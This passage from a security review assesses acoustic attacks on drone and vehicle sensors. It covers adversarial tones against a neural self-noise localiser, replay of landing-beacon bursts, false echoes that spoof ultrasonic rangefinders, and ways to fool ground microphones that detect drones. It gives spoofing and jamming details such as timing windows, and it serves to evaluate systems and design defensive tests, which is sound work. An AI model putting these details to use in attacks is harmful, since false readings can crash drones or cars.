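Someone repeating the test today could use a different room model. *Machine Learning in Acoustics* (2025), a review, describes several successors to neural acoustic fields. *Neural Acoustic Context Field* (2023) says the original method performs unsatisfactorily because it takes too little account of the acoustic information in a scene, and *Explicit Context-Driven Neural Acoustic Modeling for High-Fidelity RIR Generation* (2025) says the whole family of methods neglects the shape of nearby surfaces. Both papers promote a rival method, which is a reason to discount their criticisms somewhat.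 An easy check would be to optimise the attack in one room model and test it in another.

### The sound and its limits

The loudspeaker plays a sum of sine waves:

$$s_p(t)=\sum_{k\in K}\alpha_k\sin(2\pi k t).$$

$K$ is a fixed set of frequencies between 50 Hz and 2 kHz, and the attacker chooses the strengths $\alpha_k$. Every frequency is a whole multiple of the drone's cycle rate, so the attacker's sound repeats in step with the rotors. Shor and colleagues argue that the drone could easily detect a sound with a different rhythm. Repetition also means the attacker has to design only one cycle of the sound.

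If a cycle is one turn of a rotor at the original speed of 23.46 turns per second, $K$ contains 83 tones, from 70 to 1,994 Hz. That gives the search few controls for finding an attack that works across thousands of recordings, so the attack is unlikely to be merely overfitted to those recordings, even though Shor and colleagues appear to have tested it on the same recordings they used to design it.

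The formula lets the attacker change the strength of each tone but not its timing, except by inverting the tone with a negative strength. Adding a cosine wave at each frequency would have allowed any timing and doubled the number of controls to 166. An attacker with those extra controls could do everything this one can, so the published attack may be weaker than the strongest one possible under the same limits.

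In the simulation, the sine waves start at a fixed point in the rotor cycle. A real attacker would have to synchronise the loudspeaker with the rotors, unless the attack also works from other starting points. It might, because one sound has to work at many distances and so with many different delays, but the study reports no test with a shifted start.

The matching rhythm might not hide the sound well either. If the simulated rotors still produce nothing above 141 Hz, all but four of the 83 tones are at frequencies where the drone makes no sound. Varying the rotor timing would spread the drone's sound over more frequencies, and real rotors also make broadband noise. Still, a simple monitor that checked for unexpected high-frequency energy might catch this attack.

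To limit loudness, $\beta$ caps the sound's highest peak and $\gamma$ caps its power, computed as the sum of its squared samples. Shor and colleagues tried four values of $\beta$ from 0.01 to 1 and five values of $\gamma$ from 0.1 to 2, making 20 combinations. They chose the largest values to stay within half the average amplitude and power of the clean signal.

The limits apply to the sound at the loudspeaker, because its level at the microphones changes as the drone moves. This is a sensible way to describe the attacker's equipment, but it leaves the level at the microphones unreported. Cullen and colleagues separate the two levels for speech attacks, and doing the same would help here.

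### What the search maximises

The attacker looks for one set of tone strengths that pushes the estimated position as far as possible from the true one, on average over all recordings, while paying a penalty for breaking the limits. The evident form of the objective is

$$\max_{\alpha,\,x_p}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Big\|F\big(\{s_{\mu}^{(n)}+r(x_p,x_{\mu}^{(n)})*s_p\}_{\mu}\big)-x_d^{(n)}\Big\|^2-L_q.$$

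Here $n$ numbers the recordings, $\mu$ numbers the microphones and $F$ is the localiser. The term $s_\mu^{(n)}$ is the drone's own sound at microphone $\mu$, and $r$ is the impulse response from the loudspeaker at $x_p$ to the microphone at $x_\mu^{(n)}$. The star stands for convolution, and $x_d^{(n)}$ is the drone's true position. The penalty is

$$L_q=\max\big(0,\ \max_t|s_p(t)|-\beta\big)+\max\Big(0,\ \sum_t s_p(t)^2-\gamma\Big)+L_{\mathrm{SDF}}(x_p),$$

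whose last term grows if the loudspeaker leaves the room.

The equation that Shor and colleagues print differs from this in two important ways. It omits the drone's own sound, so the localiser would receive only the attacker's sound, and it adds the penalty to a quantity that the attacker is maximising, which would reward breaking the limits. Both appear to be notation errors, because their description of the procedure has the program add the drone's and the attacker's sounds before the localiser receives them, and they call the limits constraints. The printed equation also omits the averaging over recordings, but their description of the attack as universal implies it.

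The early version describes targeted attacks as the same problem with the true position replaced by the target. Taken literally, this means the attacker would drive the estimate away from the target, so the intended attack must minimise the distance between the estimate and the target.

Shor and colleagues call their method projected gradient descent, but they replace the projection with penalties, which discourage peaks above the limit without preventing them. Suppose the peak limit is 1, and the attacker can gain 0.5 in squared error by raising the peak to 1.2. The penalty is only 0.2, so the search accepts the louder sound. They do not report how loud the final sounds were, so the results described as "at the highest limits" may come from sounds that exceeded those limits.

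For each combination of limits, the search ran for up to 100 steps, stopping early after five steps without improvement. Each step used the entire test set, which in the apartment contained 12,575 recordings.

### From 4.87% to 37.4%

At the highest limits, the attack raised the localiser's error in the apartment from 4.87% to 37.4%. Both figures are RMS errors, calculated after Shor and colleagues scaled the coordinates to run from 0 to 1. The error rose fairly evenly across the floor, so the attack did not work only at a few weak spots.

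An error of 37.4% sounds like a localiser that still works a bit. To see whether it does, one can compare it with a drone that ignores its microphones and always reports the centre of the room. Shor and colleagues do not make this comparison, but the arithmetic is short. If the drone is equally likely to be anywhere in a square with sides of length 1, the average squared error in each coordinate is 1/12. Counting both coordinates gives

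$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{12}+\tfrac{1}{12}}\approx 0.41.$$

The answer depends on how Shor and colleagues averaged the errors, which they do not specify. The figures below all come from the geometry of the square, not from their results.

| Way of averaging | Always guessing the centre | Guessing a random position |
|---|---|---|
| Root of the mean squared distance | 0.41 | 0.58 |
| Mean distance | 0.38 | 0.52 |
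| Root of the mean squared error per coordinate | 0.29 | 0.41 |

Shor and colleagues give a standard deviation of 0.033 alongside the clean error of 0.049. This suggests that they averaged the errors of individual recordings, in which case 0.38 may be the closest match. If so, the localiser under the strongest attack does about as well as a guess made without any sound. On the other readings, it does either slightly better than the guess or clearly worse.

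The apartment isn't square, which also affects the baseline. If a room is half as wide as it is long, and both coordinates are divided by its length, always guessing the centre gives an error of 0.32. Anyone with the data could quickly calculate the best baseline from the actual positions in the test set.

The localiser still gets some information about its position under weaker attacks. In the noise experiment, the attack with $\beta=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.25$ produced an error of 0.22 at the lowest noise level, which is more than four times the clean error but well below the error of 0.38 or 0.41 from guessing.

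### Why louder attacks stopped helping

Raising the amplitude limit from 0.5 to 1, or the power limit from 1 to 2, changed almost nothing. Shor and colleagues conclude that their attack reaches its maximum effect at around the lower limits. This may be because the localiser has by then lost nearly all information about its position, so a stronger attack can do little further damage.

The limits themselves could also produce a plateau. As printed, the power limit applies to the sum of the squares of all the samples. A sound that repeats its peak of 0.5 once per turn, over the eight turns that the original localiser records, has a power of at least $8\times0.25=2$, which is the largest power limit, so raising the amplitude limit to 1 would allow no new sounds. If the program instead averages the squares, a sound whose peak is at most 1 cannot have a power above 1, so raising the power limit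 from 1 to 2 makes no difference. Either way, one of the two plateaus would appear for any localiser, however weak or strong.

A larger error is possible in principle. In the same unit square, a localiser that always reported one corner would have a root-mean-square error of 0.82. The results of the targeted attacks suggest that an attacker may be able to cause something like this.

### Choosing where the drone believes it is

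In a targeted attack, the error is the distance between the localiser's estimate and the false position the attacker chose, so a low error means the attack worked. For a target at $(-2,-4.5)$, the attack succeeded almost everywhere on the map at the largest limits, and the localiser reported roughly the same place wherever the drone was. For a target at $(8,-4.5)$, the attack failed at every limit shown, and the error maps with and without the attack were nearly identical.

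Shor and colleagues speculate that the first target lies in an oddly shaped part of the scene, where the localiser is less certain. Alternatively, the network may tend to output positions in that area whenever its input is unfamiliar, in which case many other sounds might have the same effect. Playing random combinations of the same tones and recording the estimated positions would help distinguish these explanations. There are too few targets to estimate a success rate for the targeted attack.

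The successful case also suggests that 37.4% may not be the worst case. A localiser that always reports the same place can't do better than one that always reports the best single guess. If the target is near the edge of the map, as its coordinates suggest, the localiser's true error should be considerably larger than if it always reported the centre. So the targeted search may have found a more damaging sound, at the same limits, than the search designed only to cause damage. Gradient methods often stop at a solution that small changes can't improve, even though a much better one exists elsewhere. A tester should run targeted searches at several false positions, measure the true error for each, and report the largest.

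Shor and colleagues show in simulation that targeted attacks can produce a false position estimate. They present these attacks as a way to direct a drone to a chosen place, but where the drone would fly depends on its controller and its other sensors, which the simulation leaves out.

### Where the loudspeaker stands

Most results are about the same whether the loudspeaker stays in the centre of the room or the search also adjusts its position. But in the office and the smaller room, adjusting the position helped noticeably at the lower limits.

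Adjusting the loudspeaker's position takes more computing time and memory than keeping it fixed. With a fixed loudspeaker, the computer can store the impulse responses from the loudspeaker to the microphones, whereas a moving one requires new responses and new gradients at every step. On one high-end graphics card, processing three recordings at a time, a step took 6,322 seconds and 43.5 GB of memory with an adjustable position, compared with 3,201 seconds and 12.1 GB with a fixed one. A full search of 100 steps for just one of the 20 combinations of limits would take 7.3 days instead of 3.7. Larger batches speed up the fixed version further.

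Shor and colleagues conclude that the sound matters and the loudspeaker's position hardly does, which goes further than the experiment allows. Every search started with the loudspeaker in the centre and moved it only a little. They suggest this is because the shape of the room has less influence on what the microphones receive close to the drone, which favours a central position. They also say the conclusion may not hold in rooms with many corners and recesses. The experiment shows that small moves away from the centre bring little benefit, but it didn't test a loudspeaker in a corner, behind a door or outside a window.

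An attacker is more likely to be in those places. The centre of the room is inside the drone's flying space, and in a two-dimensional simulation the drone and the loudspeaker share a plane. A loudspeaker at the centre could end up inside the drone's ring of microphones as the drone passes. For speech recognisers, *Imperio* includes attacks with no direct line of sight between the loudspeaker and the microphone. We would learn much more about a drone's exposure from a similar test than from another search around the centre.

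### Rereading the noise test

Shor and colleagues also added increasingly strong white noise to the signal. They report that noise does not affect the potential of the attack, and the total error supports this. At the highest limits, it stayed between 0.35 and 0.372 at every noise level. But the clean model's error grew with the noise, so the attack accounted for a smaller share of the total.

| Noise (standard deviation) | Error without attack | Error with strongest attack | Error added by the attack |
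|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.049 | 0.372 | 0.323 |
| 0.025 | 0.062 | 0.371 | 0.309 |
| 0.05 | 0.081 | 0.369 | 0.288 |
| 0.075 | 0.116 | 0.358 | 0.242 |
| 0.1 | 0.147 | 0.350 | 0.203 |

The last column subtracts the clean error from the total error, a calculation that Shor and colleagues do not make. This added error falls from about 0.32 to 0.20 as the clean error rises, because the total error is already close to that of a guess and has little room to grow. The fall therefore does not show that noise protects the drone.

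The weakest attack in the noise test is more informative because it stays further from that ceiling. The total error under this attack rose from 0.22 at the lowest noise level to 0.261 at the highest. Errors from independent causes add as squares, so subtracting the square of the clean error from the square of the total error gives the square of the attacker's contribution. This is about 0.046 at both noise levels, so the noise seems not to have changed the attacker's contribution, at least for this attack.

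White noise is a mild test, and Shor and colleagues call their own noise model simplistic. A drone near a ventilation unit or another drone would receive steady tones and echoes, which could interfere with particular tones in the attack.

### The missing control

The most useful missing experiment, and one of the easiest, is to play ordinary noise, or the same 83 tones with random strengths, through the loudspeaker at the same power as the attack. If the error rose to 30%, the localiser would simply be fragile, and an attacker would need neither its weights nor days of computing. If it rose to 8%, the optimisation would account for most of the attack's effect.

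The white-noise test doesn't settle this. Its strongest noise tripled the clean error, from 0.049 to 0.147, but the noise didn't come from the loudspeaker, and its power is hard to compare with the attack's. Shor and colleagues kept the noise below half the standard deviation of the clean signal, which implies a standard deviation of at least 0.2. They also kept the attack's peak of up to 1 below half the clean signal's amplitude, which implies an amplitude of at least 2. These two figures seem too far apart to describe the same steady rotor tones, and one may describe the sound at the rotors and the other the sound at the microphones.

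A tester could run the random-tone control on the existing simulation without any optimisation. Each random sound would need one pass through the test set, and a few dozen sounds would give a decent picture of how the localiser responds to loudness alone.

### From the simulation to a room with a drone in it

Shor and colleagues used a simulated loudspeaker and did not use a flying drone. The simulated loudspeaker reproduces every tone perfectly and sends sound equally in all directions. It leaves out the equipment filters that *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network* includes, which matters most for the lowest tones.

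Speech attacks give some idea of how attacks designed in simulation can fail over the air. The best over-the-air attack in *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* was designed for reverberation times that probably matched those of the real office, but it produced the exact target phrase in only 8.4% of attempts. This shows that simulating the echoes does not guarantee success over the air. The figure does not predict success rates against drones, because producing an exact phrase is much harder than causing any large position error.

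The simulated drone also never moves during a recording, so the test leaves out the frequency shifts and changing rotor pitch of real flight. Both effects would weaken this attack, but they might also make the localiser less accurate, because its training data included neither.

In three dimensions, the floor and ceiling would add echoes, and the localiser would have to estimate another coordinate. The attacker could place the loudspeaker below or above the drone, but one sound would have to work at many heights. Shor and colleagues leave the extension to three dimensions, with unknown heading and tilt, to future work.

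They also did not test a black-box attack. A first test, which would need no new equipment, would be to train two localisers on the same apartment from different random starting weights, design the sound for one, and play it to the other. If the error stayed near 37%, keeping the weights secret would offer little protection in that room. In a second test, the localiser used to design the sound would have a different network design or be trained in a slightly different room.

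It is also unclear how well the attack would work against a drone that combines several recordings. Serussi and colleagues got much of their accuracy by combining estimates from many headings, and the attack study describes nothing similar. If the attack shifts the estimates in scattered directions, combining them could remove some of the error. Combining them would not correct the error from a targeted attack that produces the same false position at every heading.

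Shor and colleagues chose this localiser because it relies entirely on the drone's own sound. They maintain that the attack applies to any acoustic localisation system, but leave systems that use external loudspeakers to future work, because an attack on those would have to account for the loudspeaker signals as well as the rotor noise.

No independent replication or follow-up attack seems to have appeared by October 2026, though one under an unrelated title would be easy to miss. According to the early version, the code would be available on publication. As of June 2026, Shor's own list of papers, *Publications*, linked to code for the original localiser but not for the attack. The attack code would show how the program measures power and averages errors, and anyone could use it to run the missing control.

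## Testing beacons, ultrasonic rangefinders and microphones on the ground

A self-noise localiser processes whatever its microphones record, so an attacker can search for any sound that disrupts it. Beacon systems respond more specifically to a coded pulse, ultrasonic rangefinders to the echo of a pulse they have just sent, and ground microphones to the tones of a drone's rotors. An attacker has to drown out that sound or imitate it well enough to be accepted. How hard this is depends on what the receiver checks before it accepts a sound.

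### A landing signal that repeats

In the MicNest landing system, the drone carries a loudspeaker and the landing platform has a microphone at each corner. *Acoustic Localization System for Precise Drone Landing*, by He, Wang and colleagues, explains how the platform picks out the drone's sound.

The drone plays short bursts that resemble white noise. Each burst is a fixed series of random numbers, which software generates from the drone's identifier and the drone plays at 48,000 per second. The platform's computer slides a copy of the series along the recording, multiplies the two sample by sample and adds up the products. When the copy lines up with the burst, the burst's contributions all add together while those of the noise partly cancel, so the sum peaks. This method, called a matched filter, improves the ratio of signal power to noise power by a factor of $N$ for a burst of $N$ samples.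 The longest burst has 2,400 samples and lasts 50 ms, so the gain is about 34 dB.

When a drone flies at 6 m/s, its movement puts the burst a full sample out of step with the copy after 57 samples. MicNest therefore cuts the copy into pieces of 240 samples and, for each piece, tries speeds in steps of 0.1 m/s to find the one that gives the highest peak.

Unrelated noise has to overcome the filter's 34 dB gain, but a copy of the burst gets the same gain as the drone's own signal. He and colleagues tested only unrelated noise. They played music between 200 Hz and 3.5 kHz from a loudspeaker 1.5 m from the centre of the platform, while the drone flew at a height of 50 m. At 65 dB, the music raised the mean error in horizontal flight from 1.13 to 1.73 m. This was a mild test even of jamming, because the music covered about a seventh of the band that the bursts use.

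He and colleagues also say MicNest resists impersonation because outsiders would find it difficult to generate the same pulses. But an attacker could record the drone's signal and replay it. The drone repeats a small group of bursts within 250 ms, so anyone nearby can quickly record the whole group. Authentication has to show both who sent a signal and that the signal is fresh. The bursts identify a drone, but nothing in them distinguishes a new burst from a recording. The experiments cover accuracy, delay, noise, flight speed, landing and two drones at once, but they don't test replayed bursts.

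MicNest runs three checks on each peak. The differences in arrival time must not exceed the time sound takes to cross the array, which is 5.4 ms for microphones 1.86 m apart. The equations for the position must have a numerically stable solution. Once the platform is following a drone, the next burst must arrive roughly when expected, within about 1.2 ms for a drone with a top speed of 8 m/s. These checks remove false peaks caused by noise, but any real loudspeaker passes the first one, wherever it stands.

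Geometry probably protects the system better. MicNest combines the direction measured by the microphones with a height from the drone's barometer and lidar. Suppose the drone is 50 m up, and a loudspeaker playing a copied burst stands 10 m from the platform and 1 m above the microphones. The sound arrives along a line that rises 1 m for every 10 m along the ground, so at a height of 50 m the system would place the drone about 500 m to the side. A simple limit on how fast the position can change would reject this. To shift the position by a believable 5 m, an attacker would have to play the sound from within 6 degrees of vertical, or use several loudspeakers to control the arrival time at each microphone separately. An assessor should therefore ask who can get close to the platform or above it, as well as who can learn the code.

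An attacker would not need a louder loudspeaker than the drone's. The drone's small loudspeaker produces 70 to 75 dB at 1 m, and spreading alone reduces this by 42 dB at 120 m. At the platform, the same loudspeaker placed 10 m away would be about 22 dB stronger than the drone's at 120 m.

A false position could matter because the drone can steer by these estimates alone. He and colleagues ran 50 landings from 120 m with only MicNest guiding the flight controller, and 47 ended within 10 cm of the target. Two of the failures came from a lost Wi-Fi connection and one from the collision-avoidance system. In commercial use, they intend MicNest to work alongside satellite positioning and visual markers, which would give the drone other position estimates to compare with MicNest's.

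### Indoor positioning with and without a beacon

In *PILOT*, Famili, Stavrou and colleagues (2022) put ultrasonic transmitters on the drone and receivers at known points in the room. They report a three-dimensional error of less than 1.2 cm. The receiver finds the signal's delay by matching its recording against a known signal, as MicNest's platform does. PILOT also corrects for temperature, which changes the speed of sound. Using the speed at 0 °C in a room at 20 °C would make a 5 m distance come out about 17 cm too short.

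The transmitter hops between frequencies in a pseudo-random order, a sequence that looks random but that a computer can reproduce. Hopping keeps echoes from interfering with the direct signal, because the transmitter and receiver have moved on to another frequency by the time a reflection arrives from a wall.

Famili and colleagues mention that armed forces use frequency hopping to avoid jamming, but they themselves use it to deal with echoes and do not list security among their contributions. Hopping stops an attacker only if they cannot predict the next frequency. If the sequence is short and repeats, the attacker can learn it from a recording, as with MicNest.

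PILOT also measures height separately, by bouncing ultrasound off the ceiling. A false sound that arrived 1 ms before the real echo would make the ceiling seem 17 cm closer and the drone 17 cm higher. The effect on the final estimate would be smaller, because a filter combines this measurement with other height estimates.

The indoor tracker AIM tracks a drone by the sound of its propellers, so it has no beacon signal to authenticate. *Indoor Drone Localization and Tracking Based on Acoustic Inertial Measurement* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2023), the extended version of the AIM work, describes how the tracker recognises four basic movements from two features of the sound.

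| | One main propeller tone | Two main propeller tones |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of the sound is steady | Hovering | Turning on the spot |
| Direction of the sound changes | Moving up or down | Moving sideways |

A drone turns or moves sideways by running some propellers faster than others, which splits the propellers' tone in two. In principle, an attacker could therefore make a hovering drone appear to be turning by adding a second tone close in pitch to the first. The added tone would have to resemble a propeller's and follow its changes in pitch. It would also have to leave the measured direction steady, which is easiest if the added tone comes from near the drone.

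Small errors in pitch could matter as well. Lift grows with the square of propeller speed, so reading the pitch 1% too high makes the lift look 2% too strong. For a hovering drone, that is a false upward acceleration of about 0.2 m/s², which would produce a height error of 2.5 m in five seconds if uncorrected. AIM partly corrects this by combining the pitch with the sound's measured direction in a filter. Its mean error in a cluttered 10 by 10 m space was already 1.89 m without an attacker. With several arrays, Sun and colleagues reduced the mean error to below 0.5 m over a range of 20 m.

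AIM also identifies the type of drone from its sound and looks up that type's mass and other properties in a database. A sound that caused a wrong identification would give the tracker the wrong mass, and every acceleration calculated from that mass would be wrong.

### How to fake an echo

An ultrasonic rangefinder sends out a pulse and times the echo. If the echo takes $t$ seconds, the distance is

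$$d=\frac{343\,t}{2}.$$

An echo that arrives 5.8 ms after the pulse means the obstacle is about 1 m away. If a false pulse arrives after 2.9 ms, the sensor reports 0.5 m.

Lou, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *SoundFence*, point out that existing sensors accept the first echo to arrive without verifying it. An attacker who only adds a pulse can therefore make an obstacle seem closer but not farther away, because the real echo would arrive before a later fake pulse. To hide an obstacle, the attacker must drown out or absorb its echo.

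The false pulse also has to arrive at the right time. According to Yan, Xu and Liu, in *Can You Trust Autonomous Vehicles*, a car's sensor transmits for about 0.3 ms, and its membrane then takes another 0.7 ms to stop vibrating. The sensor cannot detect an echo during this first millisecond, so it misses objects closer than about 17 cm. If an obstacle is 1 m away, the false pulse has to arrive in the 4.8 ms between the end of that millisecond and the real echo. If the sensor sends a pulse every 100 ms, a single false pulse sent at a random moment would succeed about 5% of the time. This is consistent with the success rate for random attempts, usually below 10%, that Lou and colleagues quote from Yan and colleagues.

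When no real echo returns, the attacker has longer to send a false one, up to the sensor's fixed timeout. For the three hobby and industrial sensors that Lou and colleagues bought, the timeout ranged from 18.5 to 60 ms, so the farthest false obstacle an attacker could create was 3.2 to 10.3 m away, depending on the sensor.

### From parked cars to a rolling suitcase

In 2016, Yan and colleagues became, to their knowledge, the first to test attacks on car ultrasonic sensors and radars. They built an ultrasonic jammer from a hobby circuit board and tried it on four cars, including a Tesla Model S. When they jammed the Tesla in its self-parking and summon modes (in summon mode, the car parks with the driver outside), it ignored obstacles and hit them. With spoofed pulses, they made cars display obstacles that did not exist. They thought an opposite sound could in theory cancel a real echo, but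 said this would take sophisticated equipment.

Jamming and spoofing can have opposite effects on a car. A false obstacle may make it stop unnecessarily, while jamming made the Tesla drive into things. The effect of jamming depends on how the sensor handles continuous noise. It could treat the noise as a very close obstacle, find no clear echo and report an open path, or report a fault, which would let the car stop and warn the driver. Testers should therefore record what a sensor reports during jamming, and not only that it stopped working, to show whether it failed safely.

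Xu, Yan and colleagues (2018), in *Analyzing and Enhancing the Security of Ultrasonic Sensors for Autonomous Vehicles*, took spoofing further. According to Lou and colleagues' summary, Xu's team absorbed the real echo and then produced steady false distances in a laboratory. A steady false distance is much harder to dismiss than one odd reading, but producing it requires many well-timed pulses in a row.

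Lou and colleagues showed that some sensors are easier to spoof because they wait a fixed time after receiving an echo before they send the next pulse. Once a false echo gets through, it also determines when the next pulse leaves, so the attacker no longer has to track the sensor's timing. The false distance then depends only on the difference between the attacker's repetition period and the sensor's waiting time.

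All three sensors that Lou and colleagues tested accepted false echoes. A blanket about 20 cm away absorbed the signal from two of them but not from the third, a weatherproof model. To test the attack in motion, they fixed one sensor and the attacking device to a suitcase and moved it outdoors at walking speed. The sensor accepted most of the false distances despite the bumpy ground. They did not try the attack on a moving car, partly for safety reasons.

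The suitcase test favours the attacker because the false source travels with the sensor and the distance between them stays almost the same. It is a fair model of a device stuck to a car, or perhaps carried by another car at the same speed. If the source is at the roadside, its distance from a moving car keeps changing. A car moving at 1 m/s travels 10 cm between pulses 100 ms apart, which shifts the arrival time of a false pulse by 0.3 ms. At 15 m/s, the shift is 4.4 ms, nearly all of the 4.8 ms in which a false echo can succeed. This helps explain why *Towards robust sensing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), a review of attacks on vehicle sensors, limits jamming and spoofing of this kind to slowly moving vehicles. But ultrasonic sensors are used mostly at low speed, so this limit still leaves much of their normal use exposed.

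### Random timing and the cost of false alarms

SoundFence, the defence that Lou and colleagues propose, randomly varies the time between the sensor's pulses from 100 to 300 ms. A real echo still arrives after the right delay, but false pulses sent on a regular schedule make the measured distances jump around. Software raises an alarm when it finds too many jumps.

Lou and colleagues tested this with the sensor and the attacking device on a table, using a blanket to absorb the real echo. The last column below assumes that the sensor takes five readings a second, or one every 200 ms on average.

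| Time between false pulses | Readings falsified | Spread of the readings (standard deviation) | Attacks detected | False alarms per reading | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 ms | 100% | 49 cm | 96.7% | 0.12% | 2.8 minutes |
| 50 ms | 100% | 246 cm | 97.3% | 0% | none recorded |
| 100 ms | 52% | 307 cm | 95.3% | 3.3% | 6 seconds |

Random timing made rapid false pulses easier to notice but did not keep them out. Lou and colleagues describe the false alarms as very few, but an alarm every six seconds would make the third detector unusable if the car braked each time. Each detector suits a different attack, so all three have to run together, and the combined system would raise false alarms at least as often as the worst of them. Lou and colleagues also seem to have chosen the thresholds and measured the results on the same data, which makes the results look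 better than they would on new data.

They acknowledge that this test may miss pulses only 1 or 2 ms apart because the readings hardly jump. It may miss a continuous sound for the same reason. *Spoofing attack on ultrasonic distance sensors using a continuous signal*, by Gluck, Kravchik and colleagues, presents such an attack, which Lou and colleagues describe as creating fake obstacles by injecting noise.

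To catch attacks that pass its first test, SoundFence compares the power of the main sound with that of the later ones. A real echo has lost energy at the obstacle and comes with weaker echoes from other surfaces, whereas a pulse straight from an attacker's transducer is much stronger than the echoes that follow it. With the best settings, this test separated all 50 real echoes from the 50 injected pulses. With other settings, it missed 20% of the attacks or raised false alarms on 14% of the real echoes. The injected pulses came directly from a transducer facing the microphone, so a better test would use an adaptive attacker, who could lower the volume and add imitation echoes.

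### Ultrasonic sensors on cars and drones today

Car makers still widely use ultrasonic sensors for parking assistance and automated parking, according to Gahm, Haller and Kriesten (2026), in *Cybersecurity Risk Assessment and Experimental Validation of Automotive Ultrasonic Sensors*. They tested a demonstration system by changing the sensor's surroundings and by attacking the data link between the sensor and the control unit. The physical changes weakened the signal considerably but did not fully stop the system from detecting objects. The attacks on the data link took moderate effort and falsified or removed measurements.

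This physical result is milder than the one with the blanket, but the two are hard to compare because Lou and colleagues used inexpensive stand-alone sensors, while Gahm and colleagues report on one automotive configuration. Neither result shows how a complete car would react. The attack on the data link enters through the vehicle's electronics rather than the sensor, but it matters for the same assessment because a car that verifies every echo is still vulnerable if someone can alter the readings afterwards.

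Recent reviews still treat the sensors as a weakness. *Survey of navigational perception sensors' security in autonomous vehicles* (Solanki, Al Amiri and colleagues, 2025) lists them as open to attack, along with lidar, cameras, radar and satellite positioning. *Overview of Sensing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Technologies* (2024) warns that false readings might keep a vehicle moving when it should stop, or stop it when it should keep going. The Tesla test is direct evidence of the first danger, though the car tested is now ten years old.

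Gluck and colleagues note that ultrasonic sensors on drones can measure height as well as the distance to obstacles. The timing is the same as in a car. If a drone hovers 1 m above the floor and a false echo arrives after 2.9 ms, its sensor reports 0.5 m. A controller that used only this reading would make the drone climb, while one that compared it with a barometer might reject it.

A wrong height can also make the horizontal position wrong. He and colleagues suggest ultrasound as one possible source of the height that MicNest needs. Suppose a drone is 50 m up and 5 m to one side of the platform, but its height sensor reports 25 m. MicNest would still measure the direction correctly, but it would calculate a horizontal offset of 2.5 m instead of 5 m. The error disappears when the drone is directly above the platform, because the offset there is zero at any height. Ultrasonic sensors rarely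 work at 50 m, but at lower heights a reading of half the true height would also halve the calculated offset.

The 2026 *Saranga* drone relies much more heavily on ultrasonic echoes, which it uses to find its way through obstacles. Its test flights in fog, darkness and snow show little about how it would respond to a deliberately false echo. A false echo could make it avoid an obstacle that is not there, and masking a real echo could cause a collision. To fool it consistently, an attacker would have to match the form and timing of its ultrasound while the drone moved and turned. Testers could first use a small transducer that travels with the drone, as in the suitcase arrangement, and then fix the transducer at one point in the room. If the attack worked only in the first case, the drone's movement would be providing much of the protection.

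### Microphones that listen for drones

Ground microphones can detect a drone that transmits no signal. Software looks for the rotor tones, and bearings from two or more microphone arrays cross at the drone's position.

Germany's Fraunhofer Institute for Digital Media Technology has developed one such sensor. heise's *Fraunhofer acoustically localizes drones* gives its range as 50 to 200 m, depending on background noise. The sensor reports once a second, and precise localisation requires several sensors. Its developers stress that it only supplements radar and optical systems.

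Low cost is part of the sensors' appeal. Stanciuc (2026), in *A Czech AI startup says it can detect drones by sound*, reports a price of €100 to €150 per sensor for a system aimed first at power grids. At that price, an operator can place many sensors, which makes up for their short range and provides the crossing bearings.

Such systems locate where the drone was when it made the sound, and a fast drone may have moved since. Sound takes 0.58 seconds to travel 200 m, and a drone flying at 20 m/s covers 12 m in that time. If the system reports once a second, the drone flies another 20 m between reports. The position error caused by a wrong bearing also grows with distance. SonicFly's ground units had a mean bearing error of just under 7 degrees, which at 200 m would put the drone 24 m to one side. Other arrays will do better or worse, but errors of this size make it much harder to point a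 camera straight at a drone 200 m away than to detect it.

A false sound would have to imitate different things depending on what the network reports. To cause a simple alarm, it might only have to reproduce the tones that the software associates with drones. A false position is harder to produce. If one loudspeaker plays a recording of a drone, the bearings from all the arrays cross at the loudspeaker, so the network would report a drone on the ground. A false flight path would require a moving source or several coordinated loudspeakers. An operator can therefore reject many false alarms by requiring a believable height and path, but only if there are enough arrays and they measure height.

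### "Non-spoofable"

Hall Lidar, an American maker of sensing equipment, makes a much stronger claim in a 2026 press release for a detector with a range of up to 200 m, or about 500 m when several units work together. The company calls the system "non-spoofable" and states that acoustic signatures "cannot be spoofed or masked in the way electronic signals can".

That sentence is true if it means only that a radio jammer cannot mask a rotor at the microphone, because it produces no sound, and that a false satellite signal will not sound like a drone. But the same is true of any microphone, and it does not make the system impossible to spoof.

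The independent range figures contradict the broader reading of "masked". Noise can cut the Fraunhofer sensor's range from 200 m to 50 m. Sound from a small source is 12 dB stronger at 50 m than at 200 m, so if spreading were the only loss, a 12 dB rise in background noise would be enough to cause this. The sensor would then cover a sixteenth of the area. Noise from wind, traffic and machinery could also shorten the range, without any attacker. MicNest's larger errors during loud music are further evidence that noise affects microphones on the ground, although that system listens for coded bursts.

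Johnson, Moore and Porter reviewed 33 studies and found that no single detection technology works reliably in all poor conditions, according to *Why Detecting Small Drones Is Harder Than It Seems* (Parker, 2026). This is a news site's account of the review, but it is consistent with the Fraunhofer developers' advice to combine sound with other sensors.

The "non-spoofable" claim is physically implausible, because microphones measure changes in air pressure and a loudspeaker can at least approximately reproduce those made by a rotor. Hall Lidar's system also uses trained models to recognise drones. Attacks on speech recognisers, such as the smartphone test in *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, show that sound from a loudspeaker can mislead trained audio models.

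This evidence does not show that anyone has fooled Hall Lidar's detector. Speech recognisers do a different job, and a detector with many microphones can check a sound's direction and movement as well as its tones. The company offers such checks, including networked three-dimensional tracking and an optional camera to confirm detections. These could make false alarms much rarer. They would also make the whole system hard to fool, but mainly because of the added checks rather than any special property of sound.

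A buyer could test the claim without knowing how the software works. The tester would play recordings of several drones through a good loudspeaker at different distances and heights, mixed with trials of real drones and ordinary noise, without telling the operators which was which. The results should give separate false-alarm rates for a single unit, a network, and a network with a camera. If the recordings set off a single unit but the network rejected them, the buyer would know that the protection comes from the network and would be lost wherever only one unit covers the ground. In a separate laboratory test, an evaluator given the detector's model could apply the kind of optimised perturbation that Shor and colleagues used on their localiser.

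## Testing sensors that were never meant to hear: gyroscopes, accelerometers and stabilised cameras

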